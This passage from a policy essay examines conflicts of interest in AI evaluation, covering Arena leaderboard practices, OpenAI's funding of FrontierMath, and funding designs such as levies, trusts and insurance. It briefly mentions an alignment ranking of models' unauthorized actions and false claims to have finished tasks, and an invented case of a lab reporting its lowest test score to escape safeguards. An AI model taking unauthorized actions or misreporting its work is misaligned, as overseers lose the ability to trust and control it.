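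LMArena's better argument is that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If 3,000 votes from before release overrate a model by 20 points and 3,000 later votes are unbiased, the combined score is 10 points too high. With 27,000 later votes instead, it is 2 points too high.

Fresh votes don't help when the lab releases a version that really differs from the one people voted on. A lab can tune its entry to please voters, and the entry's score will then stay high however many people vote. In April 2025, after complaints about Llama 4, the site's organizers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added a separate entry for the version that the public could download.

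Most evaluations have no stream of new votes to correct them. In the invented example, the labs want a low score on the cyber test because they have promised extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 35% of the tasks. Lab A's model has a true score of 40%, and the noise is 4 percentage points. If Lab A privately runs the test on 20 nearly identical versions and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 32.5%, and the model can be released without the extra safeguards. An official who knows about the other 19 runs can correct for them.

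Arena has since changed some of its rules. By late October 2026, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marked the score of any model it had tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. It also kept a public list of retired models, and nobody could stop the test of a publicly released model once it had begun. Before a model could go on the leaderboard ahead of its official release, the provider had to confirm in writing that the public would get the same model.

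But providers could still test several versions of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on how many versions a provider can test at once, such as three. Arena adopted neither for unreleased models. It still gives providers conversation data from these tests, so a company that enters more versions can collect more data.

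### When the evaluator sells to the labs

Arena launched its first paid product in September 2025, after the period that Singh and colleagues studied. It sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, and LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. By June 2026 its revenue had reached $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena therefore has much more to lose by annoying a large lab than it did as a university project.

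In October 2026, Arena added a ranking for alignment, which covers faults such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. OpenAI's models may have led simply because they behaved better, not because the ranking was biased. Someone whom neither company pays would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

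Dave and colleagues simulated the market because nobody can run the real one twice, with and without such fees. The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds and has six labs, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each lab has true abilities in six areas, such as coding and safety, that no other participant can see. Everyone sees the test scores. The main measure is the gap between a model's published score and how well the model satisfies the customers whose needs the test most closely matches.

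Dave and colleagues represent capture by making the evaluator a company. Labs pay a fee for each entry, can enter up to ten times a round and keep their best score. Paying labs also get early information about how new tests weight the six abilities. Either language models or fixed rules control the labs, funders and regulator, depending on the mode.

Capture widened the gap by 0.011 and 0.008 in the only two language-model runs. These changes are small, since the labs' abilities in most areas start between 0.25 and 0.55. With capture, market concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose by 0.041 on average in the 30 rule-based runs but fell by 0.029 in the language-model runs. Dave and colleagues consider neither change established.

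I expect almost any such model to show a wider gap, because publishing the best of several noisy scores raises a lab's score without making its customers any happier. Dave and colleagues also removed the usual three-round delay in reporting, which gave the effect its best chance to appear. The simulation is useful for suggesting hypotheses, such as that entry fees help whichever lab can best fill the extra slots, regardless of how careful it is about safety. It does not prove anything about Arena or any other real evaluator.

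### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said that its new o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems, when no other model managed more than about 2%. The same day, Epoch AI published a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions hadn't mentioned. According to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed secrecy agreements, and many didn't know who was paying.

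Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, and would get only the questions for those. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

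Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized in a comment under the forum post and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise wouldn't reassure them much, since it was unclear how anyone could check it. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. If its researchers can score every experimental model on them, they can keep the changes that raise the score, while a rival has to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model.

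Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The reserved problems were also a useful change, but Epoch AI was still preparing them when the dispute broke out, so it couldn't yet use them to check o3's score.

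None of this proved that OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. Epoch AI's test of the released o3 gave a lower score than OpenAI had announced, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* attributes OpenAI's figure to a version that used more computing power. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing time or a different subset of the problems.

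A fairer test compares a model's results on the problems OpenAI can see with its results on those Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* does this for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, a smaller and harder set, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI reports neither difference as statistically significant.

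The comparison can't rule out inflation either. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 main problems, leaving only 53 reserved problems for comparison. With a sample that small, the 10-point difference is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25. The reserved problems may also have been harder.

Mistakes may have mattered more than OpenAI's access. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had strong reasons to get the problems right, but very few outsiders could see them and report errors.

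### Evidence from drug and device studies

Medicine has enough studies to compare results by funder. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the studies without industry sponsors had favorable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

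The ratios don't show that sponsors caused the whole difference. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, or compare them with weak alternatives, which would be capture by choice of agenda. The ratios also don't transfer to AI, because AI tests change every few months and "favorable" can mean a high score or a low one. Credit-rating agencies and the pollution auditors of factories in Gujarat, India, may be closer parallels, because the companies they assessed also paid them.

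The review does help show how much evidence a comparison in AI would need. Starting from a 50% rate of favorable results, a researcher would need about 200 independent evaluations with lab funding and another 200 without it to reliably detect a ratio of 1.27. The 75 system cards described earlier contain only about 166 outside evaluations. An effect as large as the one in medicine could exist in AI without anyone being able to detect it yet, so the lack of proven cases offers little reassurance.

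### Whether reputation and competition are enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving funders and evaluators alone. An evaluator caught skewing its results may lose customers, and its rivals have a reason to expose it. Researchers can repeat doubtful work. Labs know their own models best, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI contributed technical expertise to FrontierMath as well as money. Besiroglu pointed out that labs also need honest measurements for their own research. A formal institution could take a year to approve a test that is out of date in six months. The labs could capture that institution too, since they employ most of the people who understand the subject.

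Both cases above partly support this view. Staff at a competing company investigated Chatbot Arena, and forum readers pressed Epoch AI to explain its contract. Arena and Epoch AI then changed some of their practices without an oversight body requiring it.

But the critics of Chatbot Arena could study the records it had released of many past contests, and Cohere could enter its own models to see what happened. People outside Epoch AI had no similar way to investigate. They learned of OpenAI's role when OpenAI allowed it to be disclosed, and they still depend on Epoch AI to run the comparison with the reserved problems. Organizations don't lose reputation over conduct that nobody discovers, which is the main argument for checks on secret tests and unpublished findings.

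The two views are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. Let g be what a funder gains by bending a result, p the chance of being caught, and L what the funder loses if caught. Bending the result loses money on average when p × L is greater than g. Suppose Lab A would gain $2 million in sales from dropping the phishing tasks and would lose $20 million in business if its customers found out. If the tasks are open and rivals can rerun them, p might be 50%, for an expected loss of $10 million. If the tasks are secret, p might be 3%, for an expected loss of only $600,000, so Lab A would profit on average from dropping them. An inspector who raised p to 15% would bring the expected loss to $3 million, enough to deter Lab A.

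L also depends on whether users can switch to another test. If there is no other cyber test, customers may complain but keep using this one, so exposure would cost Lab A only $8 million. A 15% chance of discovery would then no longer be enough, and the inspector would have to raise it above 25%.

So the harder a good is for outsiders to rerun or replace, the stronger the check it needs. The arithmetic covers only deliberate bending, because an evaluator who is unknowingly lenient in the hope of being invited back isn't weighing odds. The rule still applies to him, though, because someone who repeats his work may find the mistake, whatever caused it.

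### Applying the rule to four goods

| Shared good | Can outsiders rerun it? | Can users replace it? | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing software | Yes, if they can pay for computing | Yes, by copying and changing the code | Disclosure of who pays and who approves changes |
| Published research | Often, if the data and models are available | Partly | Disclosure, plus a public record of funded projects |
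| Secret test set | No | Only by building another | An inspector, independent of the payers, who sees the questions and a log of every run |
| Embedded assessment | No | Only if the lab admits someone else | Outside review of the evaluator's records, and terms that the lab can't change alone |

The case against new institutions is strong for open software. If Lab A paid for the code and left out phishing tasks, Lab B could add them and publish its own version. A committee that had to approve every change would mostly slow things down.

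Other teams can check published research fairly easily if they can get the data and the model. But they can't repeat a study that a funder persuaded researchers not to publish, and they may never hear of it. A public list of funded projects would cost very little and would let other teams ask what happened to each one.

Outsiders can't check the questions, the scoring or the number of attempts when a test set is secret. Secrecy can also introduce errors. In the main experiment of Dave and colleagues' simulation, making every test private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests. It widened the gap on the other three because they had assumed that hidden questions reward a slightly different mix of abilities from public ones. It is unknown whether real secret tests have this fault, and only someone who can see the questions could find out.

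Embedded assessment is the hardest of the four to check. The evaluator works from confidential records and conversations inside a lab, on systems that may have changed by the time the report appears. A competing evaluator can't repeat the work without the lab's consent. Competition may make matters worse, since a lab with several evaluators to choose from can pick an agreeable one. So the argument from reputation is weakest for embedded assessment, although this is also where the lab's knowledge and cooperation matter most.

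Whether a check is worth its price depends on how much harm a wrong score could do. An inspector for the cyber test at $500,000 a year would add 5% to its $10 million budget, which seems cheap when officials rely on the scores to judge whether a model is dangerous. FrontierMath is also secret, but a wrong score in mathematics does less harm. One forum commenter estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build. By that estimate, the same inspector would cost at least a quarter of the building cost every year. A larger set of reserved problems and an occasional outside review would probably be enough for FrontierMath.

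## Paying for evaluations without giving the payer control

An inspector can catch an evaluator who has distorted a result, but a different way of paying evaluators might give them less reason to distort it. The labs will probably keep supplying much of the money, since they have it and their models create the risk. But a lab can pay without choosing the evaluator, setting its fee or being able to cut off its funding. The promises of September 2026 didn't settle who would hold those powers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that they also didn't settle how to fund the evaluators.

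| Route | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets the evaluator's fee | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The lab | The lab | The lab and the evaluator, by bargaining | The lab |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Labs that join, perhaps with donors | The fund | The fund | Any lab, for its own share, by leaving |
| Mandatory levy | Every lab that the law covers | A fund administrator, if the law says so | The administrator | The legislature, or the agency that approves the budget |
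| Irrevocable trust | The company that sets it up | The trustees, or the body they fund | The trustees | Nobody, for money already in the trust; the company, for the next payment |
| Public money | Taxpayers | A government agency | The agency | The legislature or the government of the day |
| Compulsory insurance | The lab, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer and the evaluator | The insurer, or the lab by changing insurers |

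### Developer-pays and the credit-rating agencies

Under developer-pays, a lab chooses and pays the assessor, and it can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws about AI evaluators, has called such contracts a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

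A law that requires evaluations can leave this conflict in place. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to assess AI systems against set criteria. Law professor Gabriel Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that developers would typically still select and pay the IVO under this bill and similar ones.

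Critics of having developers pay for their own evaluations usually point to the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them, with AAA as the safest grade. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* reports that when an agency's analyst thought a package didn't deserve its AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies wasn't enough to prevent this. An agency that refused to give an AAA lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

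Two studies cited in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that the fees mattered. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged a class of complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Downgrades tended to follow where the two teams' accuracy differed. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

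The comparison with AI is weak in several places. Banks needed the grade because investors relied on it. Most labs in 2026 can sell a model without any outside certificate, so they have less reason to shop for a lenient one. That would change if certified labs got protection from lawsuits, as in the proposal that Scholl criticizes. Banks also always wanted a high grade, while a lab may not mind an alarming finding about how powerful its model is. Some important evaluators, including METR, take no fees from labs.

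Other differences make AI evaluation look worse than credit rating. Loan defaults eventually show which ratings were wrong, but a lenient report on a rare danger may go unexposed for years, or until a disaster happens. The rating agencies also had many clients, whereas an evaluator that specializes in the most capable models might have five and could lose a fifth of its income if one left.

A regulator doesn't need a fund to keep a firm from choosing the reviewer it pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Either the authority or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm pays in both cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. When the authority makes the appointment, the firm can't shop around for a reviewer.

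### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that a different payment system can make auditors more honest comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do it. The rules had some sensible safeguards. The state recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But the plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than an honest one would usually have cost.

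Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under a new system, leaving 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
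- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The gap was most striking for dust, where auditors put 7% of plants over the limit and the engineers who measured again put 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

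Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, when the researchers measured it about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few very high readings from plants under the old system. It falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real. Truthful reports mattered to the plants because the state could cut off their water and electricity, and had done so to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. A truthful evaluation of an AI model may change much less if nobody can impose serious consequences on the lab for a bad result.

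Every plant in the new system got central payment together with the other changes, so Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of each part. They doubt that some parts would work alone, because plants that could still choose their auditor would keep shopping for a favorable one even if a pool paid. Reported pollution jumped in the new system's plants just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which hints that this pay had an effect, but the researchers hadn't randomized the timing. Anyone who cites Gujarat to support a pooled fund should therefore also want assigned evaluators and unannounced rechecks.

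The study also didn't test a levy. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants didn't contribute to it and had no way to threaten it. The study therefore doesn't show how five labs would treat a fund that depended on their contributions.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI than rechecks. The experiment's first year involved 42 audit firms, but frontier AI has only a handful of specialized evaluators, and a random draw among three of them might pick one that knows little about hacking. A second evaluator could, however, repeat a fifth of the cyber test's runs, as long as each lab kept the tested version of its model available. It would be much harder to recheck the work of an evaluator inside a lab, because much of the evidence there comes from conversations.

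### A voluntary fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that labs pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Their model is the German inspection body TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, without waiting for a law.

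Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies, about what large US companies pay for a financial audit. That range seems to apply the rate to everything these companies spend on buildings and equipment, $19 billion to $100 billion each. They would owe less if only part of that spending went to general-purpose AI. A lab that rents its computers has little capital spending, so it would pay almost nothing unless the formula counted the rent.

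The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, would bring the founding members together and provide the fund's first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund with input from industry and civil society, and donors could also contribute money. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor and keep a list of approved methods. If the founding labs influence those choices, they can narrow what gets tested even if they don't choose the assessors.

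Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors so that nobody works on the same company for too long. This is reasonable, but Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a company, and nearly a third of the readings still falsely reported compliance. Auditors who must leave one client need another, and a reputation for leniency helps them find one. Rotation probably does more good when the fund appoints the next assessor.

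The larger weakness is that a lab can leave. Koivula and Tlaie want to punish companies that retaliate against assessors, but a voluntary fund can do no more than expel a member, which would then no longer have to contribute. The embarrassment of expulsion might be enough to deter retaliation, especially if customers notice. The fund also doesn't solve the free-rider problem from the first section, since Lab E can stay out and use the results anyway. The International Accord, under which clothing brands jointly pay for factory safety programs, charges fees on a sliding scale and also depends on companies choosing to sign.

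### An irrevocable trust

A company can make its promise more credible by giving up the money in advance. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta first put $130 million into a trust, meant to last six years, and later added $150 million. According to the Oversight Board, Meta cannot take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board's work. The trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with the board's members, and a separate set of trustees must agree before anyone ends one.

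If Meta dislikes a ruling by its Oversight Board, it can't take back money it has already given, but it can decide how much to give next. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). In May 2026 the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced a "top-up" that would secure its operations through 2028, but didn't give the amount (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). heise online reported that it was $13 million, which would last about five months at the 2024 rate (*Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*). *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (Techyes, 2026) cites a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had already reduced the board's funding earlier in the year and reportedly planned further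 cuts.

This shows that an irrevocable trust protects an evaluator only until the money runs low, when the evaluator has to please the company that could refill it. It doesn't show that the board softened a ruling to please Meta. Labs could reduce the problem by paying more at the start. A trust would need about $60 million, ignoring interest, to run the cyber test for six years at $10 million a year, and $250 million to run it forever at a return of 4% a year after inflation. That is a lot for one test, though perhaps not for a whole program of evaluations.

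A cheaper option is a contract that requires the labs to top up the trust whenever it holds less than three years of funding. If a lab refused, the evaluator would have three years to find another funder, and the public would learn of the refusal while the work was still going on.

### A mandatory levy

A levy stops labs from leaving or free riding because the law requires every one of them to pay. The United States already has one for financial auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes standards for auditors, inspects their work and can discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, explains how the payment works in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The PCAOB draws up a budget each year and divides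 a fee among public companies and broker-dealers. The fee can't exceed the expenses the law allows the PCAOB to recover, and the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows that a government can collect money from an industry by formula. But its fee pays for overseeing auditors, and each company still hires and pays the firm that audits its accounts. The fees that US drug companies have paid since 1992 are a closer model for AI, because they support the Food and Drug Administration's own review and a company can't take its drug to a rival reviewer. Even so, the company runs the trials that the agency reviews.

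A levy also moves the power to cut off funding from companies to politicians. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*, the fee fell from $375.9 million in 2025 to $306 million in 2026, after pressure from the SEC. The budget fell less, by 9.4%, partly because the board could use money it had held back the year before. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called budget oversight a "crucial check" on the board's authority and said the fee "functions as a tax", as King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports. He has a point, since a body that could set its own tax would have little reason to be careful with it. But an official who wanted fewer inspections could also use that oversight to cut the budget. A law for AI evaluations could approve the levy for several years at a time, so that one bad report or one election couldn't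 cut off the funding.

Suppose the law in the invented example adopts Koivula and Tlaie's levy rate of 0.05%, and the five labs together spend $20 billion a year on AI. The levy then raises $10 million, the cost of the cyber test. Lab A would pay half, which looks like too much dependence on one company, so the law caps each payer at 35% of the total and divides the excess among the others in proportion to their shares.

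Lab A's bill falls from $5 million to $3.5 million, leaving $1.5 million to spread across the other four labs. Those labs were paying $5 million together, so each of their bills would rise by 30%. That would take Lab B from $3 million to $3.9 million, which is over the cap, so its bill also stops at $3.5 million. The three smallest labs cover the remaining $400,000.

| Lab | AI spending ($ billion) | Levy without a cap ($ million) | After capping Lab A | Final levy | Final levy as a share of spending |
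|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.035% |
| B | 6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.058% |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.075% |
| D | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.075% |
| E | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.075% |

The cap limits Lab A's dominance, lowering the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration from 0.36 to 0.28. But the three smallest labs' bills rise by half, and they pay more than twice Lab A's rate. Lab B pays 3.5 million for a test that is worth only 3 million to it, so it would have left a voluntary fund.

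It isn't clear that capping Lab A's share is worth raising the other labs' bills. In a voluntary fund, a lab that pays half the budget can threaten to leave, and a cap weakens that threat. Under a levy, Lab A owes the money whatever it thinks of the results, so its share gives it less power. The remaining risk is that Lab A stops paying while it fights the bill in court. The fund could prepare for that by keeping a reserve of, for example, $2.5 million, half of Lab A's uncapped yearly bill. If the law must have a cap, a foundation could pay the $1.5 million that Lab A no longer owes, so that the other labs' bills don't rise.

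### Who hands out the money

Labs that are legally required to pay for evaluations could still choose their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, therefore proposes a fund administrator that would collect the fees and select, assign and pay the IVOs. It would operate under the body that decides which IVOs qualify but be governed separately, and neither companies nor IVOs would have a role in its governance. A public body would approve its budget, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year.

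The administrator would divide the money among five budget accounts:

- core verification, which pays for the evaluations themselves;
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto;
- shared methods and new entrants, for open grants that pay for training, reusable tests and the like;
- public reporting of combined findings;
- administration and oversight, including appeals and financial audits.

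Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much should go into each, so the split would be an early test of the administrator's independence. The cyber test's runs cost $4 million a year, so repeating a fifth of them would add about $800,000. Either the levy would have to rise or the evaluator would have to write fewer new tasks, and a lab that wanted an outdated test might well argue for fewer new tasks.

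An allocation committee would oversee the assignments. Its members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. IVOs would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. The committee would first check whether each bidder has the skills, staff and security for the job, then compare prices only among those that do. If several IVOs qualify, they could take turns or compete under published rules. A company could not choose its evaluator, but it could object to an assignment by documenting a conflict or a lack of qualifications.

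The IVO would receive its money at agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting its final assessment. To be paid, it must have used qualified people and followed its plan, explaining any changes. Its pay would not depend on a favorable result. It also would not earn more for finding more failures, because an evaluator paid per failure might exaggerate trivial faults.

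In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched those of engineers who had visited a random sample of plants. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay for following a plan, and would release the reserve for repeat tests when documented evidence justified them. The oversight body would review a random sample of finished evaluations. A reviewer who reads a file may miss an error that a second measurement would catch, so it would be worth spending some of the reserve on random retests.

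The design would also leave every IVO dependent on one buyer. Under the levy, an evaluator that annoys the administrator could lose all its work, whereas one paid directly by developers may still find work with other labs after annoying one of them. The committee's fixed terms and published rules would reduce this risk, as would outside money from donors. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies they describe don't exist yet.

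### Public money and the separation of rule-writing

Taxpayers could pay for the evaluations instead of the labs, as they do at the UK AI Security Institute. But government funding doesn't guarantee access to the labs' models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works through voluntary agreements with developers, and *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that industry sources described it as "sidelined".

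Governments can also stop the work suddenly. In 2026 the administration hired a head for CAISI who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials fired him within days. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, adds that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order during much of the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and couldn't talk to other agencies. A lab would have struggled to silence an evaluator so completely. An evaluator funded by both government and industry might survive such an order. The Health Effects Institute, an air-pollution research body, has long received money from both.

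Three policy researchers would use different money for different jobs. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, were responding to a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He wanted a standards body modeled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers with industry funding. They worry that an AI version would repeat the mistake of the rating agencies, and they propose to separate three functions:

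- Only non-industry money would pay for safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- Industry money would build and maintain shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body.
- Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations.

Writing specifications probably costs the least of the three, so the rule would stop labs from buying a lot of influence with a small sum. The cyber test's specification counts phishing as a cyber skill and requires extra safeguards once a model completes more than 35% of the tasks. Lab A could keep paying for servers but couldn't pay to change either provision.

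Labs could still have a little influence despite this separation. If Lab A pays for testing software that can't simulate email, nobody can run the phishing tasks, even if the specification requires them. The people writing the specification would need some say over what the equipment must be able to do. Nguyen and colleagues also don't say clearly where the neutral money would come from or whether a foundation with shares in a lab counts as non-industry. It would be safer to exclude such a foundation from funding specifications, at least until it sells the shares.

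They also want a single agreement to cover each lab's multiyear funding and model access, so that the lab can't quietly withdraw either. In the invented example, such an agreement would stop Lab E from withholding its model.

### Compulsory insurance

In an essay also published by the institute LawAI, Weil proposes replacing developer-chosen verifiers (IVOs) with compulsory liability insurance. Each lab would have to insure against harm caused by its models, and the insurer would assess the lab's risk. The insurer would have a reason to want an accurate evaluation because it would have to pay the claims if it were too lenient, whereas a lenient IVO can keep its fee after a disaster. A lab could still look for a cheaper insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own capital.

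Trout (2024) proposes combining insurance with a levy. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would require developers to pay a government agency a risk-based fee for each large training run. The fee would probably depend on effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for improvements in algorithms. The money would also help fund risk modeling and safety research by independent experts, which are public goods.

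Insurers may not want the job, however. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers lack the records they need to set prices, which would show how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. It recommends a federal incident database and a government backstop for losses too large and widespread for private insurers to absorb. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff go further in Lawfare, arguing from the history of cyber insurance that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI coverage in ways that encourage labs to reduce the risk.

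The insurance industry's supporters have interests too. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk, wrote a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on LawAI's blog. The company also helps fund AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but an insurer that sells to labs is not a neutral judge of whether labs should have to buy insurance.

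Even a careful insurer has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, because its policies limit what it pays. Suppose that each lab has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing $100 billion in damage, and that the law requires a $1 billion policy. The expected damage is $100 million a year per lab, but the insurer's share is only $1 million. An insurer that covered all five labs would expect to lose $5 million a year to such accidents. It would not pay $10 million for the cyber test even if the test prevented all of them, although the public would gain $500 million.

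Raising the required cover to $10 billion would bring the insurer's stake to $50 million and make the test well worth its cost, if any insurer would sell such policies. With a lower limit, a levy would still have to fund the test, and insurers could use the results to set their premiums. Lab A would then pay more for insurance if its model were good at hacking and badly protected, even though it had no say in who ran the test.

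## Funding safety research without letting funders alone set the agenda

An official can protect a test by assigning the evaluator and guaranteeing its pay, because a test has a set list of tasks and a way to score them. Research begins before anyone has decided which questions are worth answering, so it is especially vulnerable to capture by funders who choose those questions.

Suppose the five labs and the foundation in the invented example also give $3 million a year for research into stopping AI models from helping hackers, enough for 20 grants of $150,000. A hundred teams would like to apply, and 20 of them want to study phishing. If the proposals are equally good, phishing should get about four grants. But the call for proposals asks for work on "attacks on software", so 15 of the phishing teams don't apply. The other five compete with 80 other teams and can expect about one grant between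 them. An audit of the reviewers' decisions would find nothing wrong, because the reviewers treated every applicant fairly.

This can happen without anyone having bad motives. A fund has to narrow its subject because a call open to everything would swamp its reviewers. It matters who does the narrowing and whether a team that falls outside the call can find money elsewhere.

### Who pays and who picks the projects

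The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its own employees choose the grants, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. This lets Coefficient Giving move quickly (it approved $10 million for a mathematician's planned institute 12 days after the first conversation), but it also means few people are in a position to object.

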